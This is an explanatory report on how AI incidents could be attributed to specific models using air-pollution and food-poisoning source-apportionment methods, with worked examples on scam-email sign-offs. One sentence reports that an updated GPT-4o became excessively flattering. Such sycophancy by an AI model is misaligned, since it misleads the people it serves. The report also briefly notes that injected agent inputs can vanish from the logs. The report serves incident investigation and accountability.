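# Attributing AI incidents to specific models from mixed evidence

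## AI incidents, the evidence they leave and what it means to attribute them

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of a deployed AI system led to harm or nearly did. Attributing an incident means working out which AI model produced the harmful material and what part that model played in the harm. Investigators usually start with only some messages, a few pictures, a piece of program code or a partial log, any of which several models on the market could have produced. Air-pollution scientists face a similar problem when a filter collects dust from traffic, a steelworks and wood stoves together. They estimate how much each source contributed using a family of methods called source apportionment. How far those methods apply to AI depends on what evidence an incident leaves and what the investigator wants to know.

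The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as any event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The definition covers four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

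Other bodies define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) surveys proposals for reporting systems whose design and policy goals differ and sometimes conflict. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, also counts near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a scam in which a criminal clones someone's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer at the last moment. This counts as near harm because something outside the AI system prevented the loss. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not qualify. The wider definition is more useful for attribution because a fraud stopped by a bank employee leaves the same messages behind as one that succeeded.

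The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, and the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. Both rely heavily on news articles, so their counts depend on press coverage as well as on how many incidents occur.

### How a model produces text

A language model is a program that computes how a text is likely to continue. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands a probability of coming next. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A one-page letter takseveral hundred rounds. Image generators work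 differently but also involve chance. Many of them turn random noise into a picture step by step.

If the text so far is "Your account has been", one model might give "suspended" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "locked" 0.3, while another gives each of them 0.4. Finding "suspended" in a fraudulent email then favours the first model by 0.5 to 0.4, which is very weak evidence. But a long email contains hundreds of such word choices, and the evidence from them can add up.

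Randomness in a model's output limits what an investigator can learn by experiment. A suspected model will usually return a different text when given the same request again, so failing to reproduce an email is weak evidence that the model did not write it. Reproducing a short text is also weak evidence that the model wrote it, because several models may well produce the same sentence. Whoever runs the model can also change how random its output is through the "temperature" setting. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while a high one gives less likely tokens a better chance of being chosen.

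### Who stands behind an output

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A provider makes the model available, either by selling access through an interface or by releasing the weights. A deploying company builds a product on the model, such as a bookshop's customer-service chatbot, and usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation. The user types the request. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

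A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data, such as a law firm's past letters. It has new weights and often a new name, and its maker may have no connection to the original model's provider.

Terms for the parties to an incident vary. Atherton and McGregor use "developer" for whoever built or supplied the technology, and "deployer" for whoever operated it or intentionally used it. A fraudster with a chatbot account is therefore a deployer. Distinguishing such users from deploying companies helps with attribution, because the two hold different evidence.

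The name on the screen is a poor guide to what caused an incident, and even the right name may cover more than one pattern of behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two cases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. In May, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Attributing the second incident to Grok would be correct, but it would not identify the instructions as what needed fixing. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact version of both the model and the system around it.

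Some providers keep their models' weights on their own servers, while others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines, alter and fine-tune. A provider can log prompts and answers only when its own servers process them, so when someone runs a copy elsewhere, the provider has no logs of that use to give investigators. Whoever runs the copy, such as a hosting company, may keep a log, but a fraudster running the model at home has good reason not to.

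A provider that serves a closed model can search its records for a suspicious text while it still has them. If the model is open-weight, finding no match in the provider's records is only weak evidence that the model didn't produce the text.

### What an incident leaves behind, and who holds it

The evidence nearest to hand is usually the output itself. The more informative records tend to sit inside companies.

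| Evidence | What it can contain | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording, layout, sender and time | Recipients; the mail service or platform that carried it |
| Images | The picture, and any data in the original file | Recipients and platforms; often only the maker has the original file |
| Code | The program, its comments, its history of changes | The owner of the affected machine or code collection; the service that hosts it |
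| Records of an agent's actions | Instructions, written reasoning, use of tools, results | The deploying company; the user, if the agent ran on the user's machine; the provider, for what passed through its servers |
| Provider logs | Prompts, outputs, model version, account and session | The provider, for a limited time |
| Victims' reports | What happened, when, and what the victim lost | The victim, the police, regulators, incident databases |

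AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites, running code or placing orders, leave the richest record. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators obtain the activity logs of every component, the system's documentation, and details of its tools. The activity logs matter most for attribution because they can contain the prompts, the web pages the agent read, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and identifiers for the model and the session.

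One agent may run several models. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe sub-agents, guard models and models that judge other models' work as routine parts of an agent, so a log that identifies only the product doesn't show which model took a given step. They also warn that text an attacker has slipped into an agent's input may exist only while the agent is running, in which case it is lost unless someone stores the full input at the time.

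Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months can pass before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up slowly, and that the Act does not prescribe how to record an agent's use of tools or changes to its memory. The minimum does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for the other.

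Outsiders see much less than this. A user who complains to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching log, but the recipient of a fraudulent email has no such ID. Public databases hold no activity logs. The OECD's proposed reporting form has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and the field for the AI system's name and version is optional. The AI Incident Database accepts cases in which nobody knows the exact model, and Atherton and McGregor tell its editors not to infer a provider from writing style or from how widely people use its products. This rule is sensible for an archive of public allegations, because editors might otherwise attribute every anonymous text to the most popular chatbot. But it also means that much of the public record may be useless as ground truth for testing attribution methods.

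### Three questions inside "which model did it?"

People who ask which model was behind an incident may want to know where a particular item came from, what share of a collection each model produced, or which model caused the harm. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can all differ.

In a hypothetical fraud, a criminal sent 100 emails to small firms, and the police later recovered them all. Model A wrote 60 false invoices, Model B wrote 30 reminders, and Model C wrote the other 10 emails, each quoting a real order number that the criminal had stolen from a supplier's mailbox. At one firm, the accountant deleted the invoice unread. She found the reminder odd, printed it and did not pay. Two days later, she received an email with a real order number and transferred €40,000.

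A produced 60 per cent of the collection, but the printed page that she hands to the police came from B, and the email that led to the money transfer came from C. A detective who knew only the shares could reasonably guess that the printed page was A's work, because most of the emails were, but the guess would be wrong.

Each point also requires different evidence. To attribute the printed page to B, the police need a matching log at B's provider, or enough text on the page to distinguish B's writing from the others'. They might be able to estimate each model's share of the emails without determining which model wrote any particular one. To attribute the loss, they need the accountant's story and the time of the transfer, which they can't get by analyzing the wording.

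Even "C caused the loss" simplifies what happened, since the criminal stole the order numbers and chose the targets. The OECD's form allows for this by letting the reporter select several links between the AI system and the harm, including direct cause, contributing factor and intentional misuse. When an incident involves agents, there may be no specific model to attribute it to. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every model performs as expected and the failure arises from how they interact.

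A regulator needs attribution to decide whom to question and what else to look for. *Article 73* of the AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks, accountability and quick action among the aims. Ten complaints about one version of one model call for a single order to its provider, but if the complaints concern ten fine-tunes of a downloadable model, they may involve ten unrelated parties. A provider needs to know whether the fault is its own to repair, since it can correct or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies. A victim needs to know whom to claim against, which may not be the model's maker. Under an EU directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026,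 a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even without fault, but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The accountant's firm, which lost only money, would get nothing under that rule. The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, supply and deploy a system.

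## How source apportionment splits a mixture into its sources

Source apportionment starts with measurements at one place and works back to the sources of the material found there. Air-pollution scientists call the place a receptor and the calculation a receptor model. Dispersion models instead start with estimates of what each chimney or road emits and follow the pollutants through wind and weather to a given spot. Hopke and Cohen (2011) explain in *Application of receptor modeling methods* that scientists want both because the atmosphere is so complex that dispersion models alone often can't support good decisions.

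Hopke and Cohen illustrate receptor models with lead. The lead on a filter is the sum of the lead from vehicles, incinerators, smelters and so on. The vehicles' contribution is the amount of vehicle exhaust particles in the air multiplied by the fraction of those particles that is lead. One measurement of lead can't determine several unknown amounts. But exhaust particles and smelter particles each contain other elements too, in roughly fixed proportions. Each additional element the laboratory measures adds an equation without adding an unknown.

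### The mixing equation

Jin, Spada and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment*, write these equations in a general form:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{ik}H_{kj}, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad Y = WH$$

- $Y_{ij}$ is the measured concentration of pollutant $j$ in record $i$, where a record is one sample from one time and place. With $n$ records and $J$ pollutants, $Y$ is a table with $n$ rows and $J$ columns.
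- $H_{kj}$ is the amount of pollutant $j$ in one unit of emissions from source $k$. Row $k$ of $H$ is therefore the source profile, the typical proportions of measurable features in what that source emits. $K$ is the number of sources.
- $W_{ik}$ is the amount that source $k$ contributed to record $i$. If all the amounts are in the same unit, dividing each one by the total for the record gives the shares.

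No entry in $W$ or $H$ can be negative, because a factory can't emit a negative amount. Real measurements never fit exactly, so the model includes an error term, $Y = WH + E$.

### A worked example with three models

Suppose police recover a large collection of scam emails and suspect that three models, A, B and C, wrote them. Every email ends with "Regards", "Thanks" or "Sincerely". The police have tested each model and know how often it uses each ending.

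| | "Regards" | "Thanks" | "Sincerely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The collection | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The rows for A, B and C form $H$, the last row is $Y$, and the unknown shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ form $W$. The mixing equation becomes three ordinary equations, one for each ending:

$$0.60a + 0.20b + 0.10c = 0.38$$
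$$0.10a + 0.50b + 0.20c = 0.24$$
$$0.30a + 0.30b + 0.70c = 0.38$$

Adding the equations gives $a + b + c = 1$. A and B use "Sincerely" equally often, so the last equation is the easiest place to start. Replacing $a + b$ with $1 - c$ turns it into $0.30 + 0.40c = 0.38$, so $c = 0.2$ and $a + b = 0.8$. Putting both results into the "Regards" equation gives $0.40a + 0.18 = 0.38$, so $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$. Model A wrote half the emails, B wrote 30 per cent and C wrote 20 per cent.

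The answer isn't obvious from the collection. A wrote two and a half times as many emails as C. A favours "Regards" and C favours "Sincerely", but the two sign-offs are equally common because A and B also use "Sincerely" fairly often.

Even when we know the shares, we can't tell for certain who wrote an email from its ending. On average, 38 of every 100 emails end with "Regards", and of those A wrote 30, B wrote 6 and C wrote 2. Attributing all 38 to A would be wrong about one time in five.

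The example is also unrealistically tidy. If "Sincerely" had appeared in 40 per cent of the emails instead of 38, C's estimated share would have been 25 per cent instead of 20. And with three endings and three models, no equation is left over to check the answer. Air-pollution scientists measure many more chemicals than there are sources, so they can check whether the estimated shares fit all the measurements.

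### Chemical mass balance: the profiles are known

Chemical mass balance (CMB) is the standard method when scientists already know the source profiles, $H$, and need only the amounts, $W$. It grew out of a simpler method used in the earliest studies, which relied on tracers, features that only one source emits. Dividing the tracer's concentration in the air by its fraction of the source's emissions gives the amount of material from that source. If wood smoke were 5 per cent levoglucosan, a compound that forms when wood burns, then 0.1 micrograms of levoglucosan in a cubic metre of air would imply 2 micrograms of wood smoke.

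Good tracers are scarce, and they can stop working. Kleeman (2003), in *Review of Source Apportionment Techniques for Airborne Particulate Matter*, points out that lead was a tracer for petrol engines until most of the world switched to unleaded fuel. Some researchers used potassium as a tracer for wood smoke, but grilling meat releases it too. None of the three endings in the email example is a tracer, because each of the three models uses all of them.

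CMB needs no tracers, only profiles that differ. Watson, Chow and Fujita (2004), in *Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC*, which they prepared for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), divide the procedure into five steps:

1. Identify the types of source that contribute. This gives the candidate list, the set of sources that the investigator allows as possible answers.
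2. Choose the chemicals or other properties to include.
3. Estimate what fraction of each source's emissions each chemical makes up.
4. Estimate how uncertain the profiles and the air measurements are.
5. Solve the equations.

With more chemicals than sources, no set of amounts will usually satisfy every equation exactly. The program therefore looks for the best compromise by weighted least squares. For a single air sample, it makes this sum as small as possible:

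$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{\left(Y_j - \sum_{k} W_k H_{kj}\right)^2}{\sigma_{Y_j}^2 + \sum_{k} W_k^2\,\sigma_{H_{kj}}^2}$$

The numerator is the squared gap between the measured concentration of chemical $j$ and the concentration that the fitted amounts would produce. The denominator combines $\sigma_{Y_j}$, the standard error of the air measurement, with $\sigma_{H_{kj}}$, the standard error of that chemical's entry in the profile of source $k$. A gap therefore counts for more when these errors are small. Because the denominator also contains the unknown amounts, the program starts from a guess, solves for the amounts, recalculates the weights and repeats until the amounts stop changing.

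Early versions of CMB ignored errors in the profiles, although Watson and colleagues say these are typically much larger than errors in the air measurements. Profile errors are likely to be the larger ones for AI too. Counting the sign-offs in a folder of emails is easy, but finding out how often a model uses each sign-off takes many test runs, with prompts that may not resemble the criminal's.

The protocol includes results for a six-hour air sample taken at Welby, north of Denver, on 17 January 1997. The program fitted eleven source profiles to 83 chemical measurements. The estimated contributions added up to 49.8 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, compared with a measured 53.1, and the fit explained 92 per cent of the variance in the chemicals, which is good by the protocol's standards. But six of the eleven estimates fell below the protocol's target of twice the standard error,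 and one source came out at minus 0.25 micrograms, plus or minus 1.24. So a model can fit a mixture well overall even when the contributions of several sources are uncertain.

The largest "source" at Welby was ammonium nitrate, at 13.7 micrograms. Most of this material forms in the air from gases rather than being emitted directly. Hopke and Cohen note that none of the usual methods can trace such particles back to the original emitters without further information, such as where the air came from.

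The choice of features largely determines how many sources CMB can separate. In the studies Kleeman reviewed, measurements of metals, ions and simple carbon could resolve three to six sources, and adding detailed organic compounds raised this to eight or nine. *Source Apportionment of Airborne Particulate Matter Using Organic Compounds as Tracers* (Schauer, Rogge and colleagues, 1996) shows why organic compounds help. Diesel exhaust, meat cooking and cigarette smoke have no distinctive mix of chemical elements, but their organic compounds differ. With those compounds, Schauer and colleagues could identify up to nine types of source in air from around Los Angeles and assign about 85 per cent of the fine organic particles to direct emissions.

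### Positive matrix factorization: the profiles are unknown

Sometimes nobody has measured the sources, or nobody knows what they are. For example, particles reach the summit of Greenland's ice sheet from far away, and there is no list of the factories that emitted them. In such cases, positive matrix factorization (PMF) estimates the profiles and the amounts together, using only the measurements at the receptor. The estimated sources have no names at first, so scientists call them factors.

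PMF needs many samples in which the sources vary. A single collection of emails would be useless, because one imaginary model with the profile 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 would fit it perfectly. Fifty weekly collections might work if A wrote more of the emails in some weeks and C in others, since the endings A uses most would then rise and fall together. Kleeman reports a rule of thumb for such methods that the number of samples should exceed 30 plus half the sum of the number of chemicals and three. For eight chemicals, that means at least 36 samples.

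The analyst chooses a number of factors, $K$, and the program fills $W$ and $H$ with positive starting values. It then adjusts both tables to reduce

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{Y_{ij} - \sum_{k} W_{ik}H_{kj}}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the uncertainty of the measurement of pollutant $j$ in record $i$. Penalty terms keep every entry positive. The program can get stuck at a solution that beats its close neighbours but isn't the best overall, so the analyst runs it again from many different starting values. Finally, the analyst compares the estimated profiles with known ones and tries to put a name to each factor.

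Because of this freedom, several pairs of $W$ and $H$ can often fit the data equally well, and Kleeman calls the extra condition that PMF uses to choose among them somewhat arbitrary. Analysts also have to judge how many factors to use, though statisticians have tried to estimate the number from the data. *Bayesian Source Apportionment of Spatio-Temporal Air Pollution Data* (Frigeri, Berrocal and Guglielmi, 2025) did this and found three main sources for six components of fine particles at 32 sites in California.

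Kleeman recommends using the two approaches in turn. Methods like PMF give a rough idea of which sources matter, field teams measure those sources, and CMB then calculates their contributions.

### Coal dust and traffic in Baltimore

Residents of Curtis Bay, a neighbourhood of Baltimore, have complained for decades about dark dust in their homes, and many blame a nearby open-air coal terminal. *Source apportionment of air pollution burden using geometric non-negative matrix factorization* (Jin, Salmerón and colleagues, 2025) analysed 451,946 one-minute records from four monitoring sites between October 2022 and June 2023. Each record had eight measurements: particles in four size ranges, black carbon (soot), carbon monoxide, nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. The sensors couldn't analyse the particles' composition, so there were no chemical profiles to look up.

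The researchers used a method related to PMF that treats each record as a point in space. If there are three sources, the proportions in every record are a blend of three profiles, so the points fill a triangle with the pure sources at its corners. With enough minutes of data, each source will dominate at times, and some points will lie close to each corner. The program picks the three outlying points that span the largest triangle and uses them as the profiles.

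Three factors emerged. Factor 1 accounted for over 70 per cent of the fine and coarse particles and about 30 per cent of the black carbon. Factor 2 accounted for most of the carbon monoxide and about 70 per cent of the black carbon, nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. Factor 3 consisted almost entirely of the larger particles.

The team needed further evidence to identify a coal terminal as a source, so they compared the strength of each factor over time with the wind direction and with trail camera footage that showed when bulldozers were working on the coal piles. Those comparisons, together with a known bulldozer incident, linked Factors 1 and 3 to the terminal. Episodes of extreme intensity from these factors were longest at the site nearest the terminal, averaging about 33 and 24 minutes a day, and weakened with distance. Factor 2 followed the daily pattern of traffic.

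The case against the terminal is fairly strong because very different kinds of evidence agree. Still, Jin and colleagues describe their factors as mixtures that represent categories of source, not individual emitters. Factor 2 may be traffic, but it can't show whose trucks produced the pollution. An AI investigator who found three factors in a year of scam emails would face the same problem and would need further evidence to play the trail camera's role, such as the dates on which a provider released or withdrew a model.

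### The Hald model: counting cases

Incident reports are separate events that someone has to notice and count, unlike air samples, which contain continuous amounts of blended material. Food-poisoning researchers also work with counts of separate events. They want to know how many *Salmonella* infections come from pigs, chickens, eggs and other sources. They use subtypes of the bacterium the way air researchers use chemicals, because laboratories can identify the same subtypes in patients and in food or animals.

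*Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* (Mughini-Gras, Kooh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 720 patients, four subtypes and three food sources. Subtype 1 caused 80 cases, and tests found it in 1 per cent of samples from source 1, 2 per cent from source 2 and 1 per cent from source 3. If people are equally exposed to all three sources, the 80 cases divide in the ratio 1:2:1, into 20, 40 and 20. Doing the same for every subtype and adding up the results gives 300, 160 and 220 cases for sources 1, 2 and 3. The other 40 patients had a subtype that tests found in none of the sources, so the method can't assign them.

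Equal exposure is a strong assumption. If people were twice as exposed to source 3, the totals would change to about 241, 124 and 315, and source 3 would replace source 1 as the largest contributor. Dividing the emails with each ending in proportion to the models' profiles makes a similar assumption, that all three models wrote the same number of emails. It therefore gives A, B and C shares of 37, 32 and 31 per cent, which are closer to equal than the true shares of 50, 30 and 20.

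The Hald model, which Danish researchers developed for *Salmonella*, drops this assumption. In it, the number of human cases of subtype $i$, written $o_i$, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how counts of independent events vary around an average. The average is the sum over all sources $j$ of

$$\lambda_{ij} = p_{ij} \times M_j \times q_i \times a_j$$

- $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of cases of subtype $i$ from source $j$.
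- $p_{ij}$ is how common subtype $i$ is in source $j$, according to tests.
- $M_j$ is how much food from source $j$ people eat.
- $q_i$ is how readily subtype $i$ makes people ill.
- $a_j$ is how readily source $j$ passes the bacteria on.

Researchers know $p_{ij}$ and $M_j$ and estimate $q_i$ and $a_j$, but there are more unknowns than observations. If each $q_i$ can take any value, some set of values will fit the case counts exactly whatever the $a_j$ are, so the counts provide no information about the sources. The original model avoided this problem by giving some related subtypes the same $q_i$ and fixing the value for the most common type at 1. Mughini-Gras and colleagues warn that such choices can change the results considerably and make them look more certain than they are.

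All four quantities have counterparts in AI incidents. $p_{ij}$ is how often model $j$ produces harmful output of type $i$ in tests, and $M_j$ is how much people use the model. $q_i$ covers how likely that type of output is to cause harm that somebody reports, while $a_j$ covers whatever else makes one model's outputs more likely to end in a report, such as a popular app that shows them to children. Outsiders rarely know $M_j$, but a later version of the Hald model omits it, so that $a_j$ also covers how much the model is used. *Comparison of three source attribution methods applied to whole genome sequencing data* uses this version on *Salmonella* from the British Isles and Denmark.

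The term $q_i$ matters most for incident reports, because people, unlike air filters, choose what to report. Suppose victims were twice as likely to report an email ending with "Regards" as any other. The reported emails would then contain 55 per cent "Regards", 17 per cent "Thanks" and 28 per cent "Sincerely". Solving the mixing equation without correcting for this gives shares of 86 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and minus 6 per cent for C. The negative share reveals the error, but a milder bias would produce a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

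### What the method assumes

Both the air-pollution methods and the Hald model depend on conditions that the data can't fully confirm. PMF doesn't require known source profiles, but it assumes the profiles stay the same across samples.

| Assumption | In air pollution | In AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles are known and stable | Someone has measured what each source emits, and the mix hasn't changed since | Someone has tested each model under similar conditions, and nobody has since updated it or changed its system prompt |
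| The list includes all sources | Every source that contributes noticeably is on the candidate list | Every model that could have produced the material is on the list, including fine-tunes and private copies of open-weight models |
| Profiles are distinct | No source emits nearly the same mix as another source, or as a blend of others | No model's output closely resembles another's, or a blend of others'; fine-tunes of the same model may well fail this |
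| Features don't change on the way | Chemicals neither form nor break down between source and receptor, or scientists can correct for it | Nobody has edited, translated or selectively reported the outputs, or investigators can correct for it |
| Errors are modest and independent | Laboratory errors are small, and an error in one chemical doesn't come with errors in others | Investigators rarely misread a feature, and each item is a separate piece of evidence |

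The observations should be independent, which is easy to overlook. A criminal may ask a model for one email and send a thousand slightly different copies, all with the same sign-off. Counting them as a thousand observations would make the estimated shares look far more precise than they are. Food-poisoning researchers have a similar problem when one bad batch makes hundreds of people ill, and Mughini-Gras and colleagues report that researchers usually count only one case from each outbreak. AI investigators could likewise count one email per campaign, though they would first have to work out which emails belong together. They would then be estimating each model's share of campaigns, which may differ from its share of emails.

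## When a mixture has only one possible explanation

In the email example, only one set of shares fits the three endings: 50 per cent for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. Now suppose the police add a fourth suspect, a writing app that passes half its requests to A and half to B. The app's emails end with "Regards" 40 per cent of the time, "Thanks" 30 per cent and "Sincerely" 30 per cent. A pile of emails that A and B wrote directly, half each, has the same proportions. If the police find a pile with these proportions, the app may have produced all, some or none of it. Recovering more emails wouldn't help, because all these explanations predict the same proportions.

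Shares are identifiable when only one set of them could have produced the data, however much data there is. Precision, by contrast, describes how much an estimate would change if the police drew another sample of the same size. Four times as many emails will halve the standard error of an identifiable share, but they won't help determine a share that isn't identifiable.

### One solution when the profiles are known

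When investigators know the source profiles, the shares are identifiable if the table of profiles, $H$, has full rank, meaning that no profile is a weighted sum of the others. The app's profile violates this condition because it is half of A's plus half of B's. The weights can also be negative, so the condition excludes more than simple blends. For example, an equal mix of A and B could have the same endings as an equal mix of two other models, even if none of the four were a blend of the other three. Swapping one pair for the other would then leave the total unchanged.

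Bhardwaj and Subramanian (2026) give a short proof in both directions in *Identifiability-Aware Source Apportionment in City-Scale Advection-Diffusion Systems*. If two sets of amounts produce the same mixture, changing one set into the other leaves the mixture unchanged. With full rank, only a change of zero does this, so the two sets are identical. Without full rank, some nonzero change also leaves the mixture unchanged. If the starting amounts are large enough that this change makes none of them negative, the amounts before and after the change are both valid explanations.

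Full rank guarantees that every possible mixture has only one explanation, but some mixtures have only one even without it. If 60 per cent of the emails ended with "Regards", A must have written all of the emails, because no other suspect uses that ending so often.

For AI evidence, full rank would require testing every candidate, including products that route requests among several models. It would also require features that distinguish each candidate from any combination of the others.

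### How many features it takes

Each feature adds one equation, so separating $K$ sources requires at least $K$ features. Two features that measure nearly the same thing count as one. Watson and colleagues warn against fitting both elemental carbon and total carbon for this reason. An email's word count and character count would be a similar pair.

Checking the fit takes further features, so the EPA protocol sets a target of more than five degrees of freedom, meaning the number of features minus the number of sources. By that standard the police would need nine endings to test three models. The protocol then calculates a chi-square by dividing the weighted sum of squared gaps, which the program minimizes, by the degrees of freedom. A value above 4 suggests a missing source, a wrong profile or understated errors. The Denver sample had 72 degrees of freedom and a chi-square of 0.61.

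A good fit still doesn't show that the shares are identifiable. All the explanations involving the app fit equally well, and they still would if there were a hundred endings.

Air-pollution scientists can never measure as many chemicals as there are chimneys and exhaust pipes, so they group emitters with similar profiles into types. AI investigators would likewise have to measure more features than there are suspect models, or group models with similar profiles.

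### When two profiles nearly match

Measured profiles are rarely exact blends of one another, so they usually meet the full-rank condition. The practical problem is collinearity, when one profile almost equals another or a blend of others. Its effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose that A and B are the only suspects and the police have 1,000 emails, each an independent piece of evidence. If A's share is $a$, the probability that an email has ending $j$ is

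$$p_j = aA_j + (1-a)B_j$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are how often each model uses that ending. Fisher information measures how much one email reveals about $a$. To find it, take the derivative of $\log p_j$ with respect to $a$, which is $(A_j - B_j)/p_j$. Then square it and average over the endings, weighting each by its probability:

$$I(a) = \sum_j p_j\left(\frac{A_j - B_j}{p_j}\right)^2 = \sum_j \frac{(A_j - B_j)^2}{p_j}$$

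With $n$ emails, the standard error of a good estimate of $a$ is about $1/\sqrt{nI(a)}$.

If A and B wrote half each, the three endings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The models differ by 0.40 on "Regards", by 0.40 on "Thanks" and not at all on "Sincerely". So

$$I = \frac{0.40^2}{0.40} + \frac{0.40^2}{0.30} = 0.933, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.933}} \approx 0.03$$

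The police could say that A wrote 50 per cent, give or take about 6 points.

Now replace B with a fine-tune of A that uses the endings 58, 12 and 30 per cent of the time. The mixture's probabilities become 0.59, 0.11 and 0.30, and the differences shrink to 0.02:

$$I = \frac{0.02^2}{0.59} + \frac{0.02^2}{0.11} = 0.0043, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.0043}} \approx 0.48$$

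A share can only lie between 0 and 1, so this is close to knowing nothing. About three times in ten, the solution of the equations would be negative or above 1. To match the earlier precision, the police would need 0.933/0.0043, or about 216 times as many emails. The differences are 20 times smaller, which alone would require 400 times as many, but the number is lower because "Thanks" is now a rare ending, and the frequency of a rare ending varies less from sample to sample.

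Even 216,000 emails would be enough only if the police knew the profiles almost perfectly. If the fine-tune really used "Regards" 59 per cent of the time and "Thanks" 11 per cent, the estimate of A's share would settle at 75 per cent instead of 50, and the fit would still look perfect. Measuring the rate of "Regards" with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 240,000 test runs of the fine-tune.

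The combined share of two similar models is much easier to estimate than either share alone. Suppose model A and its fine-tune each wrote 40 per cent of 1,000 emails and model C wrote the other 20 per cent. The standard error would be 0.59 for A alone, but 0.04 for A and the fine-tune together. Watson and colleagues report the same pattern in simulated air samples, where sources with similar profiles typically get large positive and negative estimates whose sum is very close to the true total.

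They also describe simulations of how much error collinearity causes. In a city with four sources, the estimates were uncertain by about 30 per cent even when the profiles varied by as much as 50 per cent. In a city with ten sources, soil dust, coal-fired power stations and background particles had similar profiles. When the profiles varied by only 25 per cent, the average errors for those three were about 60, 50 and 130 per cent, while the estimates for the other seven were no worse than before.

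Whether two sources are too similar to separate also depends on which other sources are on the list. In one study that the protocol cites, researchers could separate diesel from petrol exhaust when vehicles were the main source of carbon, but once smoke from burning vegetation was present, they could estimate only the total for motor vehicles. Investigators may therefore be able to separate two AI models in one case but not in another with more suspects.

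Calculations meant to give steadier answers have had limited success in air-quality modelling. An early version of the CMB program offered one called ridge regression. Modellers abandoned it after a critic showed that it amounted to altering the measured profiles until the collinearity disappeared, and that its estimates didn't represent reality. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of collinearity, unknown source and removed factors*, found that their modified method gave more stable results than the EPA's program on artificial data with strong collinearity. But its results could be unsatisfactory when two very similar sources contributed very different amounts, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know which of two related AI models contributed more to an incident.

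Watson and colleagues would rather improve the evidence, preferably by measuring more chemicals, or else by measuring the profiles more precisely. If neither is possible, they would report the total for the similar sources and use independent evidence to divide it, or merge the sources into one category. As a last resort, they would drop the chemicals that make the sources look alike. For AI, the equivalent of measuring more chemicals is finding features that differ between a fine-tuned model and its parent, perhaps by testing both on the kind of request the criminal made.

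### Many solutions when the profiles are unknown

Without known profiles, $Y = WH$ has many solutions even when the data are perfect. The simplest reason is scale, because doubling every entry in a source's profile and halving the amounts from that source leaves the product unchanged. This matters little in the email example, where each model's three rates must add up to one.

The other reason is more troublesome. For any $K \times K$ matrix $T$ that has an inverse,

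$$Y = WH = (WT)(T^{-1}H)$$

If neither $WT$ nor $T^{-1}H$ contains a negative number, they fit the data exactly as well as $W$ and $H$ do. Air-pollution scientists call this rotational ambiguity. The manual for the EPA's PMF program, *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide* (Norris, Duvall and colleagues, 2014), states that infinitely many such variations exist and that banning negative contributions can't remove them all.

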